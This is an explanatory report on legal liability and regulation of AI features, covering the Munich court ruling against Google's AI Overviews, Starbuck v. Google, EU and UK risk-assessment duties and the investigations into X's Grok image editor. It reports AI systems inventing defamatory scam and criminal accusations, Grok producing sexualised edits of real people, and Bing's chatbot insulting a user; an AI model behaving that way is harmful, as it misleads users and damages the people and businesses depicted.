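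American law gives companies more protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider", generally even after someone complains about it. In 2025 a man who blamed a Google search for the abuse images that led to his conviction lost a case against the company. The federal court wrote that the law generally protects search engines from claims about how they moderate "content created by others", according to law professor Eric Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026).

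This protection has limits. The statute also counts a company as a content provider if it is responsible even "in part" for creating the information. Mealey's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts let a case against Instagram continue because the alleged harm came from the app's design and not from the content it published.

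If an AI summary accurately repeats a blogger's accusation against a plumber, Google can argue that the information still comes from the blogger. But the model might confuse the plumber with a dishonest builder of the same name. In that case no blogger would have accused the plumber, and Google would be the only party the plumber could sue.

### False scam claims about two publishers

A mix-up of this kind led to a judgment on 28 May 2026 by one of Munich's regional courts, LG München I (2026), in case 26 O 869/26. The claimants were a publishing house with twelve imprints and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

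On 20 and 26 January, someone searched Google for the name of the publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests after the name. Both times, the AI Overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. Between them, the two summaries accused the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps, demanding money from people who had already paid, changing names to avoid being traced and ignoring letters. One also described bills for "premium gold packages" after phone calls that had never taken place.

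The model had mixed in information about other companies. The first source in both summaries was a law firm's article warning about a different business, and it mentioned neither publisher. The court thought an ordinary results page would have been unlikely to show this article for such a search.

The publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter on 2 February, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to its online form. The lawyers then submitted the complaint through the form. According to the publishers, a search on 10 February still produced a summary with similar main points. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

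Google later showed different summaries, with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. It argued in court that a machine-learning revision had removed the original text and that there was no longer any risk of repetition. The judges disagreed, because Google had not made a binding promise to stop and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again.

The court issued a preliminary injunction that bars Google from repeating most of the claims. Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation, and the order also applies outside Germany.

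### Why the court treated the summary as Google's own words

German law distinguishes between someone who causes a harm directly and someone who only contributes to it. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno's post on an Oxford law blog, explains that search engines normally belong to the second group, which is why they can wait for a complaint. The Munich court put Google in the first group, on three grounds according to PPC Land.

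The court first noted that none of the linked pages contained the summary's opening "Yes", its list of warning signs or its advice to readers arranged in this way. It held Google responsible for the result because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The judges gave more weight to the invented claims. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies or accused them of switching between those companies' names.

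The last ground was that the publishers would otherwise have had no adequate remedy. They could not sue whoever wrote the source pages, because the claims did not appear there. And if Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could have done nothing about a false claim that takes some work to disprove. This is close to a regression argument, because the victim of a lie on a linked page can at least pursue its author, but an invented claim in a summary has no author outside Google.

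Holding Google liable for rewording sources would affect far more AI Overviews than holding it liable for false claims the model added. Every Overview rewords its sources, so Google could be liable for almost all of them on that ground alone. An appeal court could reject that ground and still rule for the publishers because the model had added false claims.

Google relied on the Federal Court of Justice's 2018 ruling on search results. LG München I replied that the reasons for that ruling don't apply to AI Overviews. Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone, and people don't need AI Overviews to use the internet, because the ordinary links already help them navigate it.

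Google also cited a 2013 ruling on autocomplete. The Federal Court of Justice had held Google responsible in principle for the suggestions because Google's own program combines the words. But it required Google to act only after learning of a possible violation. The Munich judges distinguished a suggested search from a finished answer. In this case, Google's autocomplete suggested the word "scam", and its AI Overview answered "Yes".

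### Can users check the links?

At the hearing, Google argued that users can follow the links and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the summary to a newspaper's front page. Under German press law, a publisher can be liable for a front-page statement that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside would correct it. The judges added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links.

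They also found that the summary contained no sign that it might be unreliable. Google could contest this. TCI Law says current AI Overviews end with a small grey note warning that AI responses may include mistakes, but it could not tell whether the note was there in January. The firm suggests a prominent warning at the top instead, and doubts that the present note is enough to make notice and takedown apply again.

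### What Google had to prove and what the publishers lost

Google submitted customer reviews that complained about unfriendly service and about subscriptions that people had paid for but not received. The court held that these did not establish the damaging factual claims in the summaries, because nobody had checked what the anonymous reviewers wrote. Google would not normally have to prove that a review it merely links to is true, but it had to provide evidence for the claims in the summaries because they counted as its own.

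The statement that the publisher was known for dubious practices counted as an opinion, and German law protects even unfounded opinions. This one lost that protection mainly because it rested on the false connection between the publisher and other companies. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinion was "the result of an algorithm" and not anyone's conviction.

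The publishers lost on two of the statements they challenged. The first was that they worked with a debt collection company. The court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The second, that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, appeared in neither summary, and the court would not ban a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs.

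The ruling may be less drastic than it appears. The publishers had complained by email and through the form, so the judges left open whether Google has to check a summary only after someone complains. A court that still required a complaint could therefore have reached the same result, as long as it did not also require the violation to be obvious.

In June, Google said it was reviewing the decision, which was "not yet final", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). A day later, Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported that Google would appeal. At the end of August, the official Bavarian copy of the judgment listed no appeal ruling, and there was no sign of one elsewhere.

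### Other German decisions

Other German courts have also considered liability for AI answers. In September 2025, before the Munich ruling, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false AI Overview could unlawfully obstruct a business. It dismissed the surgeon's claim in that case because the summary was not false, PPC Land reports. Later that month, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication, according to Vetrugno. In May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That appeal could settle some of the questions before the Munich case goes further.

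Vetrugno sees these decisions as converging, but a Berlin court took the opposite view of AI Overviews four days after the Munich judgment. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected that Google's AI answered requests for cheaper imitations by naming the company's brands and listing sellers of similar scents. The court ruled that users recognise the summaries as "a new search result format" and don't expect Google to write content of its own. It also found that Google does not control what the answers contain, because this depends on what others have published.

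The outcomes of the two cases are easier to reconcile than their reasoning. The Berlin case concerned trade marks and competition, so the perfume company had to show that Google was using the brand names in its own commercial communication. The summaries described pages that actually compared the perfumes. The company also made clear it was not complaining about Google's failure to act after a notice.

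The courts disagree directly, however, about control. The Munich judges stressed that Google alone influences the algorithms, while the Berlin judges stressed that other people supply the information. The Berlin view fits a faithful summary reasonably well, but it is less convincing for the Munich summaries because none of the linked pages contained the false connection.

According to SKW Schwarz, a law firm that compared the two cases, the special protections for search engines and hosts apply only in a limited way, if at all, once a court treats an AI answer as the provider's own statement.

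### Starbuck v. Google and Section 230

A Delaware case raises similar questions about Google's chatbots, though it doesn't concern AI Overviews. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that in 2023 Google's Bard falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. Two months later she wrote that she had tried and failed to help and had submitted her resignation. By then, Google had combined Bard with Gemini.

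On 31 July and 12 August 2025, Starbuck sent further complaints that reached Google's legal department. His lawsuit lists 22 answers dated between 14 August and 17 October, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google does not claim that these answers were true.

Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) on 24 July 2026. Google had argued that Starbuck did not allege enough facts to show that other people had received the answers, that he had suffered damage, or that Google had acted with "actual malice". Public figures must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

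At this stage Delaware courts ask only whether a claim could possibly succeed, so the judge accepted allegations that may look weak at trial. Starbuck alleged that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him, a number he got from Google's AI. Google objected that he was relying on a chatbot he accused of constantly making things up, but the judge replied that the number was at least possibly correct.

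Google assumed for this motion that an AI answer can be defamatory, and the judge took no position on that question, so the ruling does not establish that Google is liable for what its models write. It also does not resolve whether Section 230 protects generated text, because the judge's opinion does not mention Section 230, even in its summary of Google's arguments for dismissal.

In October 2025, another judge of the same court had applied Section 230 to dismiss claims against Snap, Verizon and Apple. Goldman reports in *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* that a user had created all the content in that case. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI invented both the accusations and the sources it gave for them. If he is right, his case has no outside author like the user in the Snap case.

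Starbuck's complaints may matter even though American law has no general notice-and-takedown rule for defamation. Both 2025 notices came before the answers listed in his lawsuit. If the people responsible at Google learned from the notices that the claims were false and did nothing, he could use this as evidence of actual malice.

The case could still end like *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 after evidence confirmed that users had seen warnings about accuracy. The claimant had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. Judge Adams did not reject that reasoning, but she pointed out that the Georgia court, unlike her, had evidence to consider.

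### The case against direct liability

The strongest practical objection comes from TCI Law, which agrees with much of the Munich judgment. If Google is liable for every false statement even before anyone notifies it of the error, its safest course is to stop the model from writing anything negative about people or companies. The model then wouldn't tell someone who asked about a suspicious email that it was a phishing attempt. A false scam warning harmed the publishers, but many scam warnings are true and useful.

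The problem is harder because Google's models write new text for each search. A filter would have to recognise the forbidden claims in any wording, but let through accurate warnings about the company that the model had confused with the publisher. A strict filter could easily hide those warnings along with the forbidden claims.

Google also objects to being treated as the author. It told The Decoder that it designs AI Overviews to "reflect the information that exists on the web" and that, like ordinary search results, they can occasionally miss context. At the Munich hearing, it argued that direct liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court found that Google had offered no evidence for this.

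How serious these objections are depends on what a company has to do when the model makes a mistake. The Munich case concerned only an order to stop, which German courts can issue without finding the company at fault. Paying damages for every mistake, including unreported ones, would be a much heavier burden.

A duty to compare a summary with its sources after a complaint would avoid most of this burden, and the Munich court thought such a rule might be enough. Google could keep accurate scam warnings, and no one would have to check billions of answers in advance. In the publishers' case, a reviewer who opened the law firm's article could have seen fairly quickly that it was about someone else.

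### Delistings, copyright notices and court orders

The Munich judgment helps people when the claims about them are false. It does much less for someone like Ana Ferreira, the hypothetical caterer with the old bankruptcy, because German law usually requires people to put up with true statements. She has to rely on delisting on privacy grounds instead.

Google's overall content policies include legal removals and also cover AI Overviews, so a page that Google has removed should stay out of the summaries too. The table shows how each kind of removal, judging by its terms, should affect a summary that draws on the removed page, another page or the model's training.

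| Removal | Summary uses the removed page | Summary uses another page | Model repeats its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| European privacy delisting | Should block the page in searches for the person's name | No effect until Google delists that page too | No address to delist |
| Copyright notice | Should block the page in all searches | No effect on other addresses | No effect on the model |
| Order like the one in Munich | Forbids Google to repeat the claims | Forbids Google to repeat the claims | Forbids Google to repeat the claims |

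These effects are expected rather than shown by tests. The Munich, Berlin and Delaware cases did not concern delisted pages or copyright notices, so they are not evidence that Google's AI has reused a page the company had agreed to remove.

Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* gives the example of a student whose fraternity flyer had included banned nationalist lyrics. Legal proceedings against the student were later dropped, and Google agreed to delist all 12 URLs in the request. If another page told the same story, a summary could still use it, just as it could use the blog that Ferreira never reported.

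A June 2025 copy of Google's page does not mention AI Overviews, so it leaves open the questions about generated searches and training data from Ferreira's case. The Munich judges did not need to consider data protection law because it protects people, and the claimants were companies.

Copyright notices are also limited because copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts, so a summary that retells a removed article in new words may be lawful. This reasoning does not cover a model that reproduces the original text. In November 2025 another chamber of the Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. According to lecture slides by Förster (2026), the court held that text memorised in a model counts as a copy and that the operator is liable for output that infringes copyright. The first-instance ruling concerned training and output,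 and did not decide whether a takedown notice to a search engine must also apply to the model.

A court order can avoid the problem of web addresses by naming the claims themselves. The Munich order forbids Google from making or spreading the listed statements about the publishers, whatever source the model uses. But it also refers to the particular summaries shown in court, so the parties could still dispute whether a new wording violates it.

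## The duty to assess risk before adding an AI feature

Court orders and removal procedures help people only after they have been harmed. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and the UK's Online Safety Act require services to assess the risks of certain changes before launching them. Neither duty is specific to AI, so a new AI feature needs an assessment only if it changes the risks enough. The European Commission and Ofcom are investigating whether X met these duties when it added Grok to its platform.

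### "Critical impact" under the DSA

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies its strictest duties to very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess systemic risks from "the design or functioning of their service and its related systems". Such risks include the spread of illegal content and damage to privacy, children's rights or public health. Companies must repeat the assessment every year and before launching anything "likely to have a critical impact on the risks identified".

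The DSA does not define "critical". The word "likely" means that the test depends on what a company could have expected before the launch, so a harm that nobody could have foreseen would not prove a breach. A change's effect on the risks matters more than its size. A complete redesign of a results page might not change the risks, while a small edit button under every photo could increase them greatly.

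Article 35 requires companies to act on the risks they find. According to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*, their measures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, and companies must consider how these measures affect fundamental rights, since removing too much content is also a risk. A company adding an image editor, for example, might block edits of real people or delay the launch until its filters work.

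Article 42 requires the company to send the results to the Commission and its national regulator without undue delay. The company has until three months after receiving its yearly audit report to publish them, and it can leave out confidential details. The first assessments were due in August 2023, and the public saw them about fifteen months later.

The Commission has enforced the duty to assess before a launch at least once. In April 2024 it opened a case against TikTok for failing to assess the risks of a rewards programme before launching it in France and Spain. The programme gave people points for watching videos. TikTok withdrew it, and in August the Commission made the withdrawal binding. The case therefore ended without a ruling on what counts as a critical impact.

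### "Significant change" under the Online Safety Act

The British duty has a lower threshold. Section 9 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires a platform to carry out a further risk assessment before making "any significant change to any aspect ...". The assessment must cover the effects of the change. Search engines have the same duty, and services that children are likely to use must also assess the risks to children.

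Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) says that very minor or routine changes do not count as significant, but that even a relatively minor change to a large service is likely to. A change very likely qualifies if it affects children or a large share of users, or if it alters the risks the company identified last time. It also qualifies if it materially affects "the efficacy of the measures you have put in place" against illegal content. This last criterion comes close to describing a regression, since a feature that gets around an old filter calls for a new assessment even if nobody has changed the filter.

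Suppose a social network rates its risk of child abuse images as low because it checks every upload against a hash database, then plans to add an image editor that posts its results as replies. As with Grok, the hash check would miss the new pictures, so the old assessment would no longer describe the service. Ofcom generally expects a service that bases a low rating on its safeguards to review all images "generated on a service", for example by using hash matching and classifiers together. The network would have to add a check on the editor's output or accept a higher rating, which can lead to further required safety measures.

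Ofcom published this version of its guidance in June 2026, six months after X opened Grok's editing tools to everyone. The duty in the Act is older than the guidance, and X has had to assess illegal content since March 2025.

| | Digital Services Act | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| Services that must assess | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Platforms and search engines of any size, with some exemptions |
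| Change that triggers a new assessment | A feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks | Any significant change to design or operation |
| Risks to assess | Illegal content, fundamental rights, public health and others | Illegal content, and content harmful to children |
| Who receives the assessment | The Commission and a national regulator, then the public | Ofcom if it asks, or automatically from the most important services |
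| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater |

Many of the failures in earlier sections fall outside one or both of these duties. Google's misleading summaries about liver tests could count as a risk to public health under the DSA, but bad medical advice is usually legal, so the British assessment of illegal content would not cover it. Neither duty would have applied to the Copilot fault with confidential emails, because Microsoft's office software is not a very large online platform under the DSA and the Online Safety Act exempts email.

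### Who sees the assessment

Neither law requires a company to get approval before launching a feature. The company can launch as soon as it finishes its assessment, even if the assessment is poor, so the duty's effect depends largely on whether a regulator reads it.

In the UK, companies must complete a risk assessment but have to submit it only if the regulator, Ofcom, formally asks, so Ofcom may never see it. Ofcom explained this in its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that asked whether X had submitted an assessment. Ofcom refused to answer that question because the law bars it from disclosing information about a particular business, though it confirmed that it had not fined X for failing to complete one. The public therefore can't tell whether X assessed Grok's editing tools before launching them.

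Services that Ofcom places in Category 1 or 2A, broadly the largest platforms and search engines, must also send Ofcom their risk assessment records as soon as they reasonably can and publish a summary of the findings. According to Ofcom's *Online Safety Industry Bulletin March 2026*, these duties begin when Ofcom publishes its register of such services, which it then planned to do around July.

To get earlier warning, Ofcom also asked the owners of Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in March 2026 to notify it when they had assessed a significant update. It later gave "the launch of new AI tools" as an example. Meta, Roblox, Snap and YouTube agreed, according to Ofcom's *Update: tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026), while TikTok promised to do so only "where required". Ofcom acknowledged that the request goes beyond the Act, and Slaughter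 and May's *Protecting children online* describes it as gold-plating the law. Ofcom did not ask X, because it had written only to the services most popular with children.

Once Ofcom has been notified that an assessment exists, it can ask to read it before the launch. It has reason to read closely, because it found "unacceptable issues" with many of the more than a hundred assessments it collected after the children's duties took effect. Snap had to make significant changes to its risk ratings, and its assessment of My AI had also fallen short at first.

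An Ofcom investigation into Instagram may show what the regulator considers an adequate risk assessment. In May 2026 Meta launched Instants, a feature for sending photos that disappear after one viewing. The News International's *UK regulator probes Meta over child safety risks in Instagram's 'Instants' feature* (2026) reports that many users accidentally sent test pictures because they did not realise the app would send them immediately. On 6 October Ofcom began investigating whether Meta had properly assessed the feature before launch. Free Press Journal's *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks* reports Meta's reply that Instants has built-in safeguards, such as blocked screenshots, and that it had briefed Ofcom beforehand. A briefing alone would not show that Meta had assessed the risks. Instants is not an AI feature, but the same duty applies to features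 that use AI.

### The Commission's case on Grok

The Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026. In its press release, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it said X may not have properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. X may also have deployed Grok without first sending the Commission a separate report on it. The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised".

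On the same day, the Commission extended an older case, from December 2023, to cover X's plan to have Grok choose the posts that people see. Advanced Television's *EC probes Grok, X* reports that the failures alleged in the new case would breach Articles 34, 35 and 42 if the Commission proves them, but opening a case does not decide its outcome.

The missing report may be the easier failure to prove, since the Commission knows what it received and when. X could still argue that it didn't owe a report because the change was not critical. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) notes that X had deployed Grok in various ways since 2024, including to generate images, so X might describe the editing tools as one more small step. This argument looks weak because X's safety teams had warned management about the danger, so it would be hard for X to show that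 it could not have expected a serious effect on the risks.

The Commission has already fined X €120 million under the DSA, in a December 2025 decision that did not concern Grok. The fine was over X's paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. According to eucrim, a European law journal, the archive lacked key information about advertisements and who paid for them.

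The Grok case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, when the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) published *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The same day, the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in a case it had opened in April 2024. If the Grok case took as long, preliminary findings would arrive in the second half of 2028. It may be quicker, because the Commission has said it is treating Grok as a priority. After any preliminary findings, X could still inspect the evidence and reply before a final decision.

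### Whether Grok belonged in X's risk reports

Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports for a forthcoming study and found that none mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. She also examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, which comes in three variants. She concluded that Grok is either part of X's own service or a "related system" under Article 34, and that X should have assessed it in either case.

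X's risk assessment should cover the Grok account that replies to posts and publishes pictures on X, because people there encounter it as a feature of X. The words "related systems" would also have little purpose if a platform could exclude a built-in tool because another company in the same group had made it. There is a reasonable argument for leaving out the standalone Grok app, since the Commission's designation covers X, while xAI developed Grok and also offers it through its own app and website. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* similarly distinguishes the original chatbot from the version embedded in X.

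Timing weakens part of Vergnolle's finding. X's first assessment was due in August 2023, before Grok existed, so the omission of Grok is not evidence of a failure to assess risk. X has less excuse for the later reports, because Grok could already generate images on X in 2024. The editing tools launched in December 2025, between annual assessments, and the duty to report before a launch is meant to cover such cases.

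The reports also dealt poorly with a danger that X did name. Vergnolle found that they treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling access. One report described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". An assessor who had considered Grok might have questioned that rating, given the limits of hash matching.

The Meta case suggests that naming a risk is not enough either. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission says that Meta had identified scam advertisements as a risk but that the risk remained largely unchanged over its first four annual reports. It also found that Meta had not sufficiently assessed particular tricks, such as AI-generated pictures of public figures appearing to recommend an investment. These are outsiders' uses of AI, not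 Meta's own features, and the findings are provisional. But they show that the Commission will judge the quality of an assessment as well as its existence. X's omission of Grok is more basic because it leaves no assessment to judge.

### Ofcom's case on X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation a week later. It is examining whether X adequately assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate steps to keep such content from users, and removed it quickly. The law firm Katten interprets the risk assessment question as including whether X assessed the risk before it introduced or modified Grok (*Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, Mondaq).

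In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). In May, X made public commitments to Ofcom on hate and terrorist content, but these did not settle the Grok case.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that, in certain circumstances, accounts without a verified adult age could still open pornography behind X's age gates. X fixed this problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok, when Ofcom raised it. On 14 October, Ofcom then narrowed the case by setting aside the duties that protect children from legal but harmful content, including the children's risk assessment. It made no findings on those duties and may return to them.

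For now, Ofcom has dropped the question of whether X, when it added Grok, considered what its younger users might see. Ofcom said it narrowed the case to try to reach a decision sooner. Sexual images of children are still part of the case because they are illegal content.

As of that October update, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not announced a provisional decision against X. It aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let X respond. In the most serious cases it can also ask a court to make internet providers block a site, though Ofcom (2026) stresses that the law sets a high bar for this.

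### Chatbots outside the Online Safety Act

Ofcom's case concerns X and not xAI, because the Act mostly regulates services where people share content with each other or search the web. On 3 February Ofcom explained that the Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot produce pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, the rules generally do not apply to an image it makes without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic or the user can share it with the chatbot's other users.

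The same picture can therefore fall under different rules depending on where someone makes it. X's duties on illegal content apply if a man asks Grok on X to undress a colleague and Grok posts the result in a thread, but not if he makes the picture in Grok's own app and keeps it on his phone. Ofcom concluded that it was "currently unable" to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service and could only consider whether xAI had proper age checks for pornography.

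The gap is smaller for companies that add a chatbot to an established platform. Ofcom explains in an open letter that the Act still covers a social network when its chatbot lets people share what it generates with other users. A private chat with an assistant inside the same network is less clearly covered. The picture or text might be just as harmful, but it reaches only the person who asked for it.

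This also gives companies a reason to move a risky feature from the platform to a separate app like Grok's. Moving an image editor there would not make its pictures harmless, since users could still upload them to X or elsewhere.

Other British laws cover part of the gap. Since 6 February 2026, it has been illegal to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask for one to be created. That law applies to the person who types the request. The Information Commissioner's Office is also investigating how X and xAI developed and used Grok under data protection law, which applies whether or not users can share the results. The government said it would look at how to regulate chatbots, and Ofcom pointed out that only Parliament could extend its powers.

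### A new ban or better enforcement

In response to sexual deepfakes, the EU added a ban to its AI Act on AI "nudification" tools and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which has applied since 2 December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether new provisions are the best answer when the EU could vigorously enforce the ones it has. She thinks the DSA's risk rules should already have helped prevent the Grok scandal.

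She has a good case on X. An honest assessment in late 2025 would have had to consider what people would do with a tool that edits strangers' photos, and Article 35 would then have required X to act on the findings. If the Commission can't enforce these duties when much of the content is plainly illegal, a second prohibition won't give it more investigators or make X cooperate. A new ban could even become an excuse to neglect the older case.

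But the DSA duty applies only to very large platforms and search engines. It doesn't cover a small app that sells fake nudes to a few thousand customers, and its application to Grok's standalone app is at best uncertain. The AI Act regulates AI systems themselves, so the ban can apply to tools like these even when they aren't part of a social network. A regulator can also look at what the tool does, without having to prove that the company should have expected a "critical impact".

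The ban covers only one kind of harm. It would not have made Reddit consider how Reddit Answers might look beside a medical forum, or made Google test its health summaries with twenty different wordings. Even for Grok, a rule about nudity may not cover all the bikini pictures. A duty to assess each risky change can cover features that legislators have not thought of, provided that the company completes the assessment before launch and a regulator checks it while there is still time to change the product.

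## Why organizations let protections lapse

A risk assessment helps only if someone in the company has the time and authority to act on it. X's safety teams had reportedly recognised the danger of AI image tools before xAI opened Grok's editor to everyone in December 2025, so a lack of foresight does not explain that failure. Causes such as unclear ownership, the wrong incentives, too few staff and weak control over changes seem more likely.

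Much of the evidence comes from a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui and colleagues. They obtained internal documents and interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of whom spoke anonymously because they feared for their careers. The main claims about ownership, usage targets, warnings and staffing each rest on two people, and readers can't tell whether they were the same two each time. Musk, X and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed questions.

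### Divided ownership

X's staff enforced the social network's rules, but xAI's engineers controlled the model whose output was breaking them. xAI owned X, but two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams still found it hard to work out which xAI team to contact with concerns.

A moderator at X who found fifty of Grok's image edits in one morning could presumably remove the posts, but would need someone at xAI to change the prompt, the filter or the edit button. If the moderator's message went to the wrong team, Grok would keep editing images for new requests. At the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated for early January, each hour of delay would have added about 11,400 sexualised images.

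Hospitals face a similar problem whenever one doctor takes over from another. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) studied nine hospitals that introduced a fixed routine for these handoffs. The outgoing doctor explains how ill each patient is, what the next doctor must do and what might go wrong, and the incoming doctor repeats the main points back. Medical errors fell by 23%, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. A software company could similarly have its moderation team list every rule the old product enforces, then have its AI team explain where the new feature will apply each one.

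Complaints can also get lost inside a single company. Microsoft tested a chatbot in India before adding it to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* describes a post on a Microsoft forum reporting that the bot had told a user she was "irrelevant and doomed". A customer service representative replying to complaints there asked whether the problem had anything to do with Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, later said nobody had complained, then acknowledged his team had missed some cases.

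This evidence is stronger than the evidence about X because the posts were public and a named executive admitted the mistake. No older Bing rule covered how a search engine should talk to users, so the insults were not a regression. But a complaint about a violation of an existing rule could go unnoticed on the same forum.

MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), a reposted news item, reports that Musk answered criticism of xAI's safety staffing by saying safety is everyone's job. Shared responsibility can encourage engineers to speak up, but moderators can't tell from it whom to call.

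### What companies reward

Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk repeatedly promoted a measure called "user active seconds" in meetings at xAI. It tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. Users often leave after a refusal but ask for more after getting a picture, so a team can raise this number by removing refusals. The measure does not account for harm to the woman in the photo. If it covered replies on X, it may also have counted the time Ashley St. Clair spent asking Grok to stop.

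The Post also verified source code containing xAI's instructions for its AI companions. One instruction told the chatbot to "toss in a fun question" if the conversation stalled. The code is better evidence of a push for engagement than anonymous recollections, but it concerns companions, not photo editing. It doesn't prove that the usage measure led xAI to launch the editor or weaken its safeguards.

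Managers may also have ignored warnings because nothing terrible had happened yet. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle's rocket seals as normal because the shuttles kept returning safely. Similarly, Grok had reportedly been undressing people in images since the spring of 2025, and users had complained publicly. If those months passed without serious consequences for the company, another warning in the autumn might have seemed exaggerated. This is only a possibility, since no manager at X or xAI has publicly explained the decision.

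Other companies also reward speed. Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch, according to the NPR investigation *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). At OpenAI, some safety staff felt pressure to rush tests of GPT-4o to meet a May 2024 launch date, three anonymous people said in a report carried by the Sun Journal. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a party for the model.

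### Too few people to check

xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals, two people told Siddiqui and colleagues. But that team worked on major harms such as cyberweapons, so its size doesn't show how many people at X and xAI were checking for sexual images. A small group of senior leaders also covered product safety and the model's behaviour, and three of them announced their departures in early December. xAI merged the editing tools into X that same month. The timing is suggestive, but nobody has shown that these three opposed the launch or could have stopped it.

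X also had fewer moderators after Musk's cuts in 2022, as Dodds points out in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for an engineer to build systems that detect abuse and child safety violations.

Even a simple feature takes many hours to check. If an old product has 20 rules and the new feature appears in five places, there are 100 combinations to check. At an hour each, one person would need two and a half weeks, and would have to repeat some of the work after every update.

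Meta has tried to reduce this work through automation. Human reviewers previously had to approve a change before Meta released it to billions of users. Allyn and Bond report that under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" listing the risks and requirements. The team then verifies for itself that it has met the requirements. According to internal documents, Meta would automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

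A questionnaire can miss risks to older protections if it lacks the right questions or the team doesn't understand the answers. For example, developers of an image generator could truthfully answer no when asked whether their feature lets people upload pictures. They might then find nothing on the form to warn them that the upload scan won't check the generated pictures. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

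Meta disputes NPR's description. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta", according to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. He said that people write the rules in advance, software applies them, and human reviewers handle difficult cases. This could protect old commitments better than relying on memory. Once someone has written a rule that every deletion must also reach backup copies, the software will apply it each time, while a tired reviewer might forget it.

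Meta's privacy reviews are an inherited commitment, required since 2012 under an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. The company said technology could now handle routine work (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Internal documents and Meta's statements show how the new process works, but nobody has traced a particular failure to it.

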